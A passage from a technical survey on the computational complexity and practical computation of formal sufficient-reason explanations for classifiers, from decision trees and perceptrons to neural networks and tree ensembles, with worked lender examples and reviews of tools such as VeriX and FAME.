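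To prove that trees can encode problems this hard, Barceló and colleagues start with a network of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Deciding whether at most $k$ points can be chosen so that every other point has an arrow from one of them is also NP-complete. For the network $1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4$, the tree has one feature per point, and all four are true in the instance. It tests 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order and outputs yes if all are true. If it reaches a false feature, it tests the points with arrows into that point and outputs yes if at least one of them is true. So it outputs no only when some point and every point with an arrow into it are false.

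To rule this out, we must fix, for every point, either the point itself or one with an arrow into it. The smallest set that does this is {1,3}. The set {1,2,4} is also a minimal reason, but it has three features. Unlike the perceptron's features, these have no fixed ranking, because feature 2 is useless once we have fixed 1 and 3 but completes a reason when added to {1,4}.

### Neural networks

A *multilayer perceptron* is a basic neural network in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In the version that Barceló and colleagues study, a unit inside the network outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are 0 or 1, such a unit can compute "not $x$" as $\max(0, 1-x)$ or "$x$ and $y$" as $\max(0, x+y-1)$. A network can therefore reproduce any logical formula without being much larger than the formula.

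Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a network's decision is coNP-complete. If the network reproduces a formula, the empty set is sufficient for a yes exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables, and testing whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

Deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for these networks. The proof starts from a problem that Christopher Umans had shown to be $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. Given a formula made of terms joined by "or", the task is to decide whether $k$ or fewer literals from one particular term are enough to make the whole formula true. The proof can't simply turn the formula into a network and explain an instance in which that term is true, because a sufficient reason for the instance could also use variables from outside the term, which the original problem doesn't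 allow.

Barceló and colleagues avoid this problem by writing $k+1$ versions of the formula, each with its own copies of the outside variables. The network outputs yes only if every version is true. A reason with at most $k$ features can't fix a copy in every version, so in at least one version the literals from the chosen term must make the formula true by themselves.

For a network with 1,000 features, we can find a minimal reason with 1,000 calls to an oracle that checks sufficiency. The number of calls needed to find a smallest reason may grow exponentially with the number of features.

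### Other classifiers

The table summarises the results for a wider range of classifiers. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the standard beliefs are correct.

| Classifier | Checking a set | Finding a minimal reason | Deciding whether a reason of size $k$ or less exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, naive Bayes | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree, d-DNNF circuit | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
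| Monotone classifier | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard in general |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance, fixed number of neighbours | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features, one neighbour | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features, fixed number of three or more | coNP-complete | hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Decision set or list | coNP-complete | hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
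| Random forest, boosted trees | coNP-complete | hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

A *naive Bayes* classifier treats each feature as separate evidence for or against a class. It adds up the logarithms of this evidence, so it behaves like a perceptron. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), finding one minimal reason for a decision by either classifier takes little more time than reading the input, and an algorithm can list all the minimal reasons, taking polynomial time to find each next one. The full list may still be very long.

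For a *monotone* classifier, raising a feature's value never turns a yes into a no. To check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for an accepted instance, we set all the other features to their lowest values and run the classifier once. Smallest reasons can still be hard to find. In the earlier example, the lender has 20 requirements and accepts two documents for each. If one document can count towards several requirements, the smallest reason is the smallest collection of documents that meets them all, and finding it is again a hitting-set problem.

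A *d-DNNF circuit* combines features with "and" and "or" so that the parts joined by "and" never share a feature and the parts joined by "or" are never true together. We can therefore count the approved inputs in one pass, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or". A set of features is sufficient for an approval if, with those features fixed, the count equals the number of inputs that match them. The original lender's rule has this form. If we fix high salary and high savings, $E \wedge S$ covers the employed applicants and $\neg E \wedge V$ covers the unemployed ones, so {S,V} is sufficient.

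Without these restrictions, even readable rules become hard to explain. A *decision set* is a list of conditions, any one of which leads to approval, with rejection as the default. Checking whether the empty set is sufficient means checking whether the conditions together cover everybody, which is coNP-complete. A *decision list* applies the first rule that matches. Decision sets are the special case in which every rule before the default says "approve", so the same difficulty arises for decision lists. Ordyniak and colleagues therefore warn that decision sets can be harder to explain than decision trees, despite their simple if-then form.

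A *random forest* takes a majority vote among many decision trees. It can imitate a decision set with $r$ conditions by using one small tree for each condition and $r-1$ trees that always approve. A majority of these $2r-1$ trees is $r$, so the forest approves exactly when at least one condition holds. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) builds on a conversion of this kind to prove the $\Sigma_2^p$ result for smallest reasons, and points out a gap in an earlier attempt. It also cites a 2021 result by Izza and Marques-Silva that, for random forests, deciding whether a set of features is a minimal reason is in the class $D^p$. This class combines a coNP question, here whether the set is sufficient, with an NP question, here whether removing any one feature breaks the guarantee.

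A *nearest-neighbour* classifier gives an input the majority class among the $k$ most similar training examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) shows that how hard it is to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason depends on how similarity is measured. With straight-line distance, a flat boundary separates the points closer to one example from those closer to another. Each class's region is therefore a union of flat-sided shapes, and the number of shapes is polynomial if $k$ is fixed. Fixing the features in the set leaves a flat slice of the space, and linear programming can determine whether that slice meets a region of the other class. If distance is instead the sum of the differences in each feature, the boundaries are no longer flat, and checking is coNP-complete for three or more neighbours.

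### When one of the numbers is small

These results apply when every quantity in the problem can grow at once. *Parameterised complexity* studies how hard the problem is when one number, such as the size of the reason, stays small. For trees, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), an earlier version of Ordyniak and colleagues' work, uses the obvious method of checking every set of at most $k$ features, which takes about $n^k$ checks for $n$ features. With 100 features, there are 166,751 sets of size three or less, but more than 17 trillion of size ten.

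We would prefer a running time like $2^k \times n^2$, in which $k$ doesn't affect the power of $n$. Problems with an algorithm of this general kind are *fixed-parameter tractable*. Finding a smallest reason for a tree probably isn't one of them. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that its proofs make the problem W[2]-hard, which is strong evidence that the power of $n$ has to grow with $k$. (Those proofs also cover reasons that only make the class probable, for which even a minimal reason is NP-hard to find.)

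For ensembles, the number of models matters more than their size. We can check a set against a few decision trees by going through every combination of one leaf from each tree and seeing which are possible. Three trees with 50 leaves each have 125,000 combinations, whereas 100 trees with four leaves each have about $10^{60}$. Checking a set, and therefore finding a minimal reason, takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. Bassan and colleagues recommend using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones if explanations are a priority. Finding a smallest reason is still NP-hard, even for one tree.

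Even two linear models can be hard to explain when combined. Suppose one accepts if the weights of the true features add up to at least 1,000,000, the other accepts if they add up to at most 1,000,000, and both must accept. Each is trivial to explain alone, but together they accept only if the total is exactly 1,000,000. Deciding whether they accept any input therefore means deciding whether some of the weights have exactly that sum, which is the NP-complete *subset-sum* problem. Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for two linear models. They also prove that deciding whether a reason of size at most $k$ exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for five. Subset sum is hard only when the weights have many digits, so this doesn't show that two models with small whole-number weights are hard to explain.

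### Reasons for every input at once

We could also look for a set of features that is sufficient for every instance, meaning that their values always determine the output. For the original lender, the smallest such set is {E,S,V}, because the classifier uses all three of these features and never uses T.

Bassan and colleagues (2024) prove that a non-constant classifier has exactly one minimal set of this kind, which contains every feature that can by itself change the output for at least one input. The deletion procedure therefore ends with this set whatever order it tries the features in, and the set is also the smallest. Because the set is unique, the problem of finding a smallest one becomes solvable in polynomial time for trees and drops from $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons.

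For perceptrons, the problem goes from polynomial to coNP-complete. In the example with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, feature $d$ matters because the other weights can add up to 5, one short of the threshold. If the threshold were 5, $d$ would never matter, since no selection of 5, 3 and 2 adds up to 4. Deciding whether a small weight ever matters is thus another subset-sum problem. When we explain a single accepted instance, we only have to consider the worst case, which is easy to find.

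### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

Barceló and colleagues propose a precise version of the common claim that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They call one class of models *more c-interpretable* than another, with respect to some question, if answering the question falls into a strictly lower complexity class for the first than for the second. For smallest sufficient reasons, both trees and perceptrons are more c-interpretable than multilayer perceptrons, as the common claim suggests.

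Whether trees or perceptrons are easier to explain depends on the question. Finding a smallest reason is easier for perceptrons. Trees are easier if we want to count how many of the inputs matching some fixed features get a yes, or to find a set of features that works for every instance. Neither is easier for minimal reasons, which Barceló and colleagues left out for lack of space. The depth of a neural network also matters in theory, but their result is coarse. Under further assumptions, finding the fewest features to change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

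Barceló and colleagues present their results as a test of whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common opinion. They don't claim to have found the right definition, because most definitions refer to what people understand. They also acknowledge that their notion covers only the worst case and depends on the chosen questions.

A reason that is easy to compute may still be too long for a person to use. For example, a majority vote among 1,001 features is a perceptron, and a computer can find a smallest reason for a unanimous vote almost instantly, but that reason has 501 features. Questions about reasons that are hard to answer for neural networks in general can also be easy for a small network. A network with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, so we can answer any of these questions about it by listing them all.

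The measure also depends on how we write the classifier down. A decision tree can compute the majority vote among 21 features, but it needs at least 352,716 leaves labeled yes. That is the number of inputs with exactly 11 true features. Each of these inputs needs a path that tests all 11, because otherwise the answer could still be no, so no two of them can share a path. Explaining the tree takes time polynomial in its size, but the tree is far larger than the perceptron that makes the same decisions with 21 weights.

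So complexity seems a poor measure of whether people can understand a model. It is a better guide to whether a lender could routinely give applicants explanations with a guarantee, which is useful to know when choosing a model. Bassan and colleagues use the idea in a similar way, distinguishing "computational interpretability" from human understanding.

### Does the hardness matter in practice?

Marques-Silva calls it a misconception that computationally hard problems can't be solved on a large scale. Satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a formula true, and modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. He concludes that problems that are intractable in theory are hardly ever intractable in practice, and mentions that formal explanations for random forests have been faster to compute than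 heuristic ones. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues report nearest-neighbour experiments that also support his view. With one neighbour, they could compute explanations for data with hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes, even where the problem is NP-hard.

A hardness proof shows only that every fast algorithm fails on some classifiers and instances, and the ones in the proofs are usually artificial. Still, it is probably too strong to say as a general rule that hardness hardly ever matters in practice. Solvers do well on formulas with structure they can exploit, but they can fail on much smaller formulas without it. Success with NP-complete problems also doesn't necessarily extend to $\Sigma_2^p$-complete ones, where an explainer may have to call the solver many times.

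A polynomial algorithm can still be slow. For $k$-nearest neighbours with straight-line distance, the number of regions to examine grows roughly as the number of training examples to the power $k$. With 500 examples in each of two classes and $k = 5$, there can be about 2.6 trillion regions.

For large classifiers, the number of checks justifies settling for a minimal reason instead of a smallest one. Doubling the number of features doubles the number of checks in the deletion procedure but squares the number of sets to consider in an exhaustive search for a smallest reason.

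## Computing minimal reasons for neural networks and tree ensembles

The deletion procedure checks sufficiency once per feature, but for a neural network or a large tree ensemble, each check is a hard problem. Researchers usually pass these checks to a general-purpose solver, which needs the model written as a list of constraints.

### A network as constraints

Most networks in this literature use *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which output the total of their weighted inputs and a constant if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A mixed-integer solver can't take this rule as it stands. It works with linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. Ignatiev and colleagues use an encoding by Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo, which splits the total into a positive part $y$ and a negative part $s$:

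$$\sum_j a_j x_j + b = y - s, \qquad y \geq 0, \quad s \geq 0,$$

$$z = 1 \rightarrow y \leq 0, \qquad z = 0 \rightarrow s \leq 0, \qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

The variable $z$ is a switch. If $z = 1$, then $y$ is 0 and the total is $-s$, which isn't positive. If $z = 0$, then $s$ is 0 and $y$ equals the total. Either way, $y$ is the unit's output. Without the switch, the solver could add the same amount to $y$ and $s$, making the unit's output too high.

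The lender's rule fits into a network with two such units:

$$y_1 = \max(0,\, E + S - 1), \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\, V - E).$$

The network approves an applicant if $y_1 + y_2 > 1/2$. The unit $y_1$ outputs 1 for an employed applicant with a high salary, and $y_2$ outputs 1 for an unemployed applicant with high savings. For everyone else both outputs are 0.

To test whether {S,V} is sufficient for our applicant's approval, we set $S = V = 1$, leave E and T free, and add the rejection condition, $y_1 + y_2 \leq 1/2$. The encoded units become $E = y_1 - s_1$ and $1 - E = y_2 - s_2$. Neither left side can be negative, so $y_1 = E$ and $y_2 = 1 - E$, and the outputs always add up to 1. The solver finds no solution, so {S,V} is sufficient. If we fix only $E = 1$, the solver finds a solution with $S = 0$, so {E} isn't sufficient.

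For a larger network, the question is still whether some input matches the instance on the fixed features, satisfies the constraints for every unit and gives another class at least as high a score as the predicted one. Many networks end by converting the scores into probabilities, but the encoding can leave out this step because it doesn't change which class ranks first. Each step of the deletion procedure frees one more feature and repeats this check. If no such input exists, the feature stays free.

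### Smallest reasons and compiled models

Ignatiev and colleagues find a smallest reason by collecting counterexamples. Every sufficient set must contain at least one of the features in which a counterexample differs from the instance. The algorithm picks a smallest set that meets this condition for every counterexample found so far, then uses the solver to check whether the set is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver returns a new counterexample. For the lender's applicant, the algorithm might run like this.

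| Round | Set tested | Rejected applicant found | Differs in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | unemployed, low salary, low savings, higher tax rate | E, S, V |
| 2 | {E} | employed, low salary, low savings, lower tax rate | S, V, T |
| 3 | {V} | employed, low salary, high savings, higher tax rate | S |
| 4 | {S} | unemployed, high salary, low savings, higher tax rate | E, V |
| 5 | {E,S} | none | |

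No single feature hits all four sets of differences, so no sufficient set is smaller than {E,S}. Each round involves a hitting-set problem as well as a call to the solver.

Shih and colleagues instead compile the classifier into a decision diagram first. For the lender, the diagram would test employment and then either salary or savings. One pass through the diagram determines whether a set is sufficient, so compiling can be worthwhile when many people want explanations from the same classifier. But the method can't give any explanations until the diagram is finished, and Marques-Silva writes that compiling complex models raises very significant problems of scale. A solver needs no diagram, but it has to solve a hard problem for every feature of every instance.

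### The 2019 experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues reported the first experiments with this method on neural networks in 2019. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, and allowed 30 minutes per dataset to explain every example on a laptop. With a mixed-integer solver, computing a minimal reason took less than a second on average for each dataset. The reasons contained 60.5% of the features on average, ranging from 28.5% for congressional votes to 86.7% for a dataset about types of glass. For some inputs no feature could be dropped, so the only reason was the whole input.

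The search for smallest reasons finished in time on nine of the twelve datasets. On those nine, smallest reasons contained 52.6% of the features and ordinary minimal reasons 58.2%, a difference of less than one feature per explanation. For data on hepatitis patients, smallest reasons averaged 9.4 features and took 2.9 seconds to find, while minimal reasons averaged 11.4 features and took 0.06 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues consider minimal reasons the better alternative, and these figures support that view.

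Ignatiev and colleagues also looked at the voting record of a Republican for whom Shih and colleagues' shortest reasons contained nine votes. The reasons for four separately trained networks' decisions contained three to five votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that networks may generalise better than the earlier Bayesian classifier. But the reasons explain different classifiers' decisions, so the comparison doesn't show that either method finds shorter reasons.

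Reasons were much harder to compute for images. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3, from 784 pixels. Finding a minimal reason took about 53 seconds, and the reason contained 63.9% of the pixels, or roughly 500. They found no smallest reason within an hour.

The appearance of these reasons depended on the order in which the procedure tried the pixels. When it went from the top left to the bottom right, it dropped the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting reason was correct but gave a person little idea of why the image shows a 3. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre, or with the dark ones, produced reasons that seemed more natural. However, a reason concentrated at the centre isn't evidence that the network relies more on the central pixels, because the researchers chose an order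 that favours keeping them.

Even with the better orders, the reasons for a 1 didn't follow its shape. Some 3s cover all the pixels of a 1, so a reason has to include dark pixels beside the stroke to rule out a 3. The stroke alone wouldn't be sufficient, even though it would look like a better explanation.

### Faster checks over the whole feature space

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ activation patterns. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) shows the effect on running time, using an Australian credit dataset with 14 features. Explaining a fixed group of applicants took 32 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each, 150 seconds with three layers and 6,156 seconds with four, so doubling the number of hidden units made the task about 190 times slower.

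Queiroz and colleagues try to make each check easier by *slicing* the feature space. They cut the range of a feature in half and run the solver on each half separately. A set is sufficient for the whole space exactly when it is sufficient in both halves, so the reasons stay the same. Within one half, the total inside a unit may always be positive or always negative, so the unit no longer needs a switch. For example, if we slice the lender's network by employment, $V - E$ can't be positive in the employed half, so $y_2$ is always 0 there.

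The experiments sliced up to three randomly chosen features, giving up to eight parts. For the four-layer networks, three slices cut the time by 37% on the credit data and by 40% on heart-disease data. Three slices made the computation slower on two of the other three datasets, and slicing never helped with two hidden layers. Slicing worked best where it removed the most switches. Even the best result saved less than half the time, while going from three to four layers on the credit data made the computation 41 times slower.

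*Bound propagation* can avoid the solver. It uses the range of each input to compute a range for every unit, one layer at a time. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the set is sufficient. In the lender's network, fixing {E,S} at $E = S = 1$ makes the output $y_1$ equal to 1. The total $V - 1$ lies between −1 and 0, so $y_2$ is 0. The sum is therefore always 1, and {E,S} is sufficient.

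For {S,V}, however, employment can be 0 or 1, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ each range from 0 to 1. The method allows for a sum of 0 because it ignores that one output rises when the other falls. The bounds are therefore too loose to show that {S,V} is sufficient, and the solver has to check it.

In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) check whether these ranges settle the question before each solver call. When they don't, the ranges still make the question easier, because a unit whose total can't change sign no longer needs its switch. The explanations are the same as with the original method. For a network with six layers of 12 units that recognises digits from 64 features, the time for 180 images fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds, or about two seconds per image. For a network with six layers of eight units on the 784-pixel digits, the time for 20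 images fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. The new method was slower for several smaller networks.

Figures from Gomes and colleagues suggest that calculating and using the bounds adds more than a little overhead, contrary to what they say. In the run that took 2,513 seconds, the solver took only 0.13 seconds. Nearly all the time therefore went on work outside the solver, and a more efficient program might save much of it.

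Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that there had been "no observable improvements" in computing unrestricted reasons for neural networks since 2019. As a claim about speed on a given small network, this is too harsh, since Gomes and colleagues' best result is a ninefold improvement. But it is fair about the size of network the methods can handle. The 2019 networks had up to 20 hidden units, and those in these two newer papers have fewer than 100. Computing an unrestricted reason for a 784-pixel image still takes about two minutes.

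### Reasons that hold near the instance

Much of the recent work settles for a weaker guarantee. A *distance-restricted* reason has to guarantee the class only for inputs within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the instance:

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v} \rVert \leq \epsilon \,\wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c.$$

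For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel. If no pixel is fixed, the formula holds when no small change to the image changes its class. Engineers call this property *local robustness* and have spent years building tools to verify it. These tools can also test the formula with some pixels fixed, so they can serve as the oracle in the deletion procedure.

The example of the lender's applicant shows how the reasons depend on the radius, measured here as the number of features that change. With a radius of zero, the only input considered is the applicant herself, so the empty set is sufficient. With a radius of one, the only possible rejection comes from a low salary, so {S} is the only minimal reason. With a radius of two, she could also be rejected for losing both her job and her savings, so the minimal reasons are {E,S} and {S,V}, the same as with no limit on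 the radius. In general, a reason at radius $r$ only has to hit the contrastive explanations with at most $r$ features.

A set that is sufficient at a large radius is also sufficient at any smaller one, because there are fewer inputs to cover. As the radius grows, the smallest reason can therefore get longer but never shorter. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes size as inversely related to the radius, but this seems to be a slip, since the paper adds that a larger radius makes the bounds looser. If the instance is robust at the chosen radius, its only minimal reason is the empty set, which is correct but doesn't explain why the network predicted that class.

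Restricting the free pixels to a small radius around their original values gives up most of the original guarantee. In typical experiments on digits, each free pixel can change by at most 5% of the range from black to white, so a black pixel can turn dark grey but never white. Since the change can go in either direction, it covers at most a tenth of the pixel's range. If 560 pixels are free, the guarantee covers at most one in $10^{560}$ of the inputs that an unrestricted reason with the same pixels would cover. A person who sees the highlighted pixels without the radius could easily think that the rest of the image doesn't matter, but the guarantee holds only if the rest stays almost the same.

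### VeriX and FAME

In 2023, Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced VeriX, which computes distance-restricted reasons for neural networks. They showed that the order in which it tries to free pixels strongly affects the size of the reason and the time needed to compute it. Its 2024 successor, VeriX+, tries to free half of the remaining pixels at once. If that fails, it splits the half again, until it reaches single pixels. This gives the same result as testing one pixel at a time, usually with fewer calls to the verifier.

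FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, uses bounds on the whole network to decide which pixels to free. Its bounds are linear formulas in the input features, which makes them tighter than the plain ranges above. For {S,V} in the lender's network, the bounds would be $y_1 = E$ and $y_2 = 1 - E$. These add up to 1, so the set would pass without a solver.

Linear bounds also show how much each free feature can reduce the predicted class's lead over other classes. In an example from the FAME paper, the predicted class has a guaranteed lead of 10 points over one class and 20 over another. The features can reduce these leads by at most the following amounts.

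| Feature | Cost against rival 1 (lead 10) | Cost against rival 2 (lead 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

FAME could free any one of these features, but freeing all three could reduce the 10-point lead over rival 1 by 12 points. It therefore calculates the largest share of any lead that each feature could remove, and frees the features with the smallest shares first. Feature 3 comes first at 30%, followed by feature 1 at 40%. Together they could reduce the leads over rivals 1 and 2 by 5 and 11 points, respectively. FAME then keeps feature 2 fixed, because freeing it too could eliminate the lead over rival 1.

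Bounds get looser when more features vary. FAME first computes them assuming that at most a few pixels change at once, and frees a group no larger than that limit. It then recomputes the bounds and looks for another group. When it can't free any more pixels, the remaining set is sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels that FAME couldn't identify from the bounds.

To obtain a minimal reason, Boumazouza and colleagues first run a quick search for counterexamples. If freeing one more pixel leads to a counterexample, every sufficient subset of the current set contains that pixel, so that pixel needs no exact check. VeriX+ then tests the undecided pixels.

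They compared the methods on two networks for handwritten digits and two for traffic signs. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers of 10 units. The others start with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image. Each free pixel value could change by up to 5% for digits and 1% for signs. The table gives the average number of features in a reason and the average time.

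| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME's bounds alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME's reasons are consistently smaller, but they are smaller on only three of the four networks. The time savings are more convincing, although they almost disappear on the fully connected digit network if the reason must be minimal. In practice the bounds alone seem good enough. On the convolutional digit network, the search for counterexamples left 104 pixels undecided on average, but VeriX+ removed only about nine of them. On the other three networks it removed less than one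 on average.

FAME also produced reasons for a larger network on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory, a ResNet with five convolutional layers that classifies small colour photographs. FAME freed only five or six of the 1,024 pixels in its first round, but repeated rounds raised the average to 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The remaining 548 pixels are sufficient within a radius of 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range, but nobody has shown that they are minimal. The paper also reports 241 freed pixels after a further refinement step, although that step can only increase the number. The two averages may come from different images.

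### Tree ensembles

Exact reasoning has gone further with tree ensembles than with neural networks. Tree ensembles are simpler to encode because a tree compares each feature with a fixed list of thresholds. If an ensemble compares salary only with 20,000 and 30,000, the encoding only has to record which of three ranges the salary is in. Each tree contributes the score of exactly one leaf, and the constraints specify which feature values lead to which leaf.

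Suppose the lender uses two boosted trees and approves applicants with a positive total score. The first tree gives unemployed applicants 0, and gives employed applicants +1 for a high salary and −1 for a low one. The second gives employed applicants 0, and gives unemployed applicants +1 for high savings and −1 for low savings. To test {S,V}, we look for the lowest total among applicants with high salary and high savings. That total is 1, because every such applicant gets 1 from one tree and 0 from the other. Minimizing each tree separately would give a total of 0, and so a rejection, but the two leaves it combines require the applicant to be both unemployed and employed.

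A *MaxSAT* solver can check whether a set of features is sufficient for a tree ensemble's prediction. It takes constraints that must hold and weighted constraints that it may break, and finds the solution with the greatest total weight. The structure of the trees goes into the constraints that must hold, and the scores of the leaves become weights. With the features in the set fixed, the solver finds the largest lead that each rival class could have over the predicted class. If no rival can get ahead, the set is sufficient. Marques-Silva credits such solvers, together with sophisticated encodings, with making it possible to explain fairly complex ensembles, and adds that *incremental* solving was instrumental. An incremental solver reuses its earlier work, which helps because consecutive checks in the deletion procedure differ by only one feature.

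Solvers can also determine whether a feature $t$ is relevant by looking for a sufficient set that stops being sufficient without $t$. One method uses a solver to propose a set that fails without $t$, then checks whether the full set is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample identifies features of which the next set must include at least one. For random forests, Marques-Silva reports that this method is orders of magnitude faster than giving a solver the whole problem at once.

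### Networks that provide their own reasons

Another way to avoid the solver is to train a network to report a reason along with its prediction. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) adds a second output that scores each feature from 0 to 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form the reason.

During training, the network processes each input twice. In the second pass, the features it reported as the reason keep their values and the others change. Training penalises wrong predictions, changes of class in the second pass, and large reasons. Without the penalty on size, the network could avoid class changes by always reporting the whole input as the reason.

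The guarantee the network learns to approximate depends on how the features outside the reason are changed. Replacing them with fixed values, such as black pixels, tests a single alternative input. Replacing them with random values tests a sample of inputs, while an attack searches for a small change that alters the class. On image data, Bassan and colleagues used attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.12.

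| Dataset | Share of input in the reason | Reasons that withstood the test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

The network produces a reason in a fraction of a millisecond, even on ImageNet, which exact methods can't come close to handling. But these aren't minimal sufficient reasons as defined earlier. The attack found counterexamples to almost one in five ImageNet reasons, and not finding one for the rest doesn't prove them sufficient. The method also doesn't check whether any feature in a reason is unnecessary. And since the training resembles robustness training, a tiny reason may pass because small changes rarely affect the class, whichever pixels are fixed.

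The method is also limited to explaining networks trained in this way. A bank that already uses a network would have to replace it, and the explanations would then describe the new network's decisions.

### Reasons stated over prototypes

A list of 300 pixels isn't a very readable explanation, even if those pixels are guaranteed to suffice for the decision. *Prototype networks* compare parts of an image with patches from the training images, called prototypes, and add up the similarities to get a score for each class. One can then give reasons such as "this part of the image closely resembles this bird's beak".

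*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) studies when such statements guarantee the class. The simplest method lists prototypes in descending order of similarity until the unlisted ones can't change the result. Suppose classes A and B have three prototypes each, and each class's score is the sum of its nonnegative similarities. The similarities are 5, 4 and 1 for A and 2, 1 and 1 for B. If we list only the 5 and the 4, A scores at least 9, but each unlisted similarity could be as high as 4, so B could score 12. If we also list the 2, no unlisted similarity can exceed 2, so B scores at most 6 and A must win.

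Geometry can make the list shorter. If two prototypes are 10 units apart and a part of the image is 2 units from one of them, it must be between 8 and 12 units from the other. This argument was limited to networks that measure straight-line distance, and Soria and colleagues extend it to others, including the many newer networks that measure similarity by the cosine of an angle. One minus the cosine isn't a true distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality. It is 1 between directions 90 degrees apart, but only 0.29 from each of them to the direction halfway between. Angles do satisfy the inequality, so the method bounds the angle and converts that bound into a bound on similarity. This takes only arithmetic, with no calls to a solver.

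The guarantee applies to every image for which the network computes the listed similarities. It doesn't cover the earlier layers, which turn pixels into the representation that the network compares with its prototypes. A change to the image that a person would barely notice might alter the similarities, and the explanation would no longer apply. A reader also has to trust that the network's measure of similarity to a beak matches human judgment.

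### Errors in explainers

Marques-Silva points out that formal guarantees only matter if one can check the explainers for bugs. In 2025 he, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza and Alexey Ignatiev published a case study of PyXAI, a publicly available explainer, in which they found such bugs.

Mistakes can occur even when the definition and algorithm are correct. The encoding may use "less than" where the model uses "at most", or the solver may round numbers differently from the model. Many mixed-integer solvers also accept values that are only nearly whole. For instance, Gomes and colleagues' encoding includes the constraint $y \leq u z$, where $y$ is a unit's output, $u$ is its highest possible output, and $z = 0$ means the unit is off. If $u$ is 10,000 and the solver accepts 0.00001 as zero, a unit that should be off can output 0.1.

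If an error produces a false counterexample, the explainer keeps a feature it could have dropped. We can catch this by running the original model on the counterexample to see whether the class changes. An error that hides a real counterexample is worse, because the explainer then drops a feature required for the guarantee. Testing the model on random inputs that match the explanation may reveal the mistake but can't prove there is none. Some satisfiability solvers can output a proof that no solution exists, and a much simpler program can verify it. The proof covers only the constraints, so someone still has to check that they describe the model correctly.

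## Whether every feature in a minimal reason makes a difference

Suppose an explainer has no bugs and correctly reports {E,S} for the lender's applicant. She will probably conclude that her job and her salary both made a difference to the decision. The argument for that conclusion goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation should include only features that the output depends on.
2. We can't drop any feature from a minimal sufficient reason without losing the guarantee.
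3. If we can't drop a feature from a sufficient set, the output depends on that feature.
4. So a minimal sufficient reason includes only features that the output depends on, as an explanation should.

Premise 2 is just the definition, but premise 3 is false if "depends" has its most natural meaning, *single-change dependence*. In this sense, the output depends on a feature if it would differ when that feature changed and all the others stayed the same. We can't drop employment from {E,S}, because the lender rejects an unemployed applicant with a high salary and low savings. But that person differs from our applicant in both employment and savings. If our applicant lost only her job, the lender would still approve her because of her savings.

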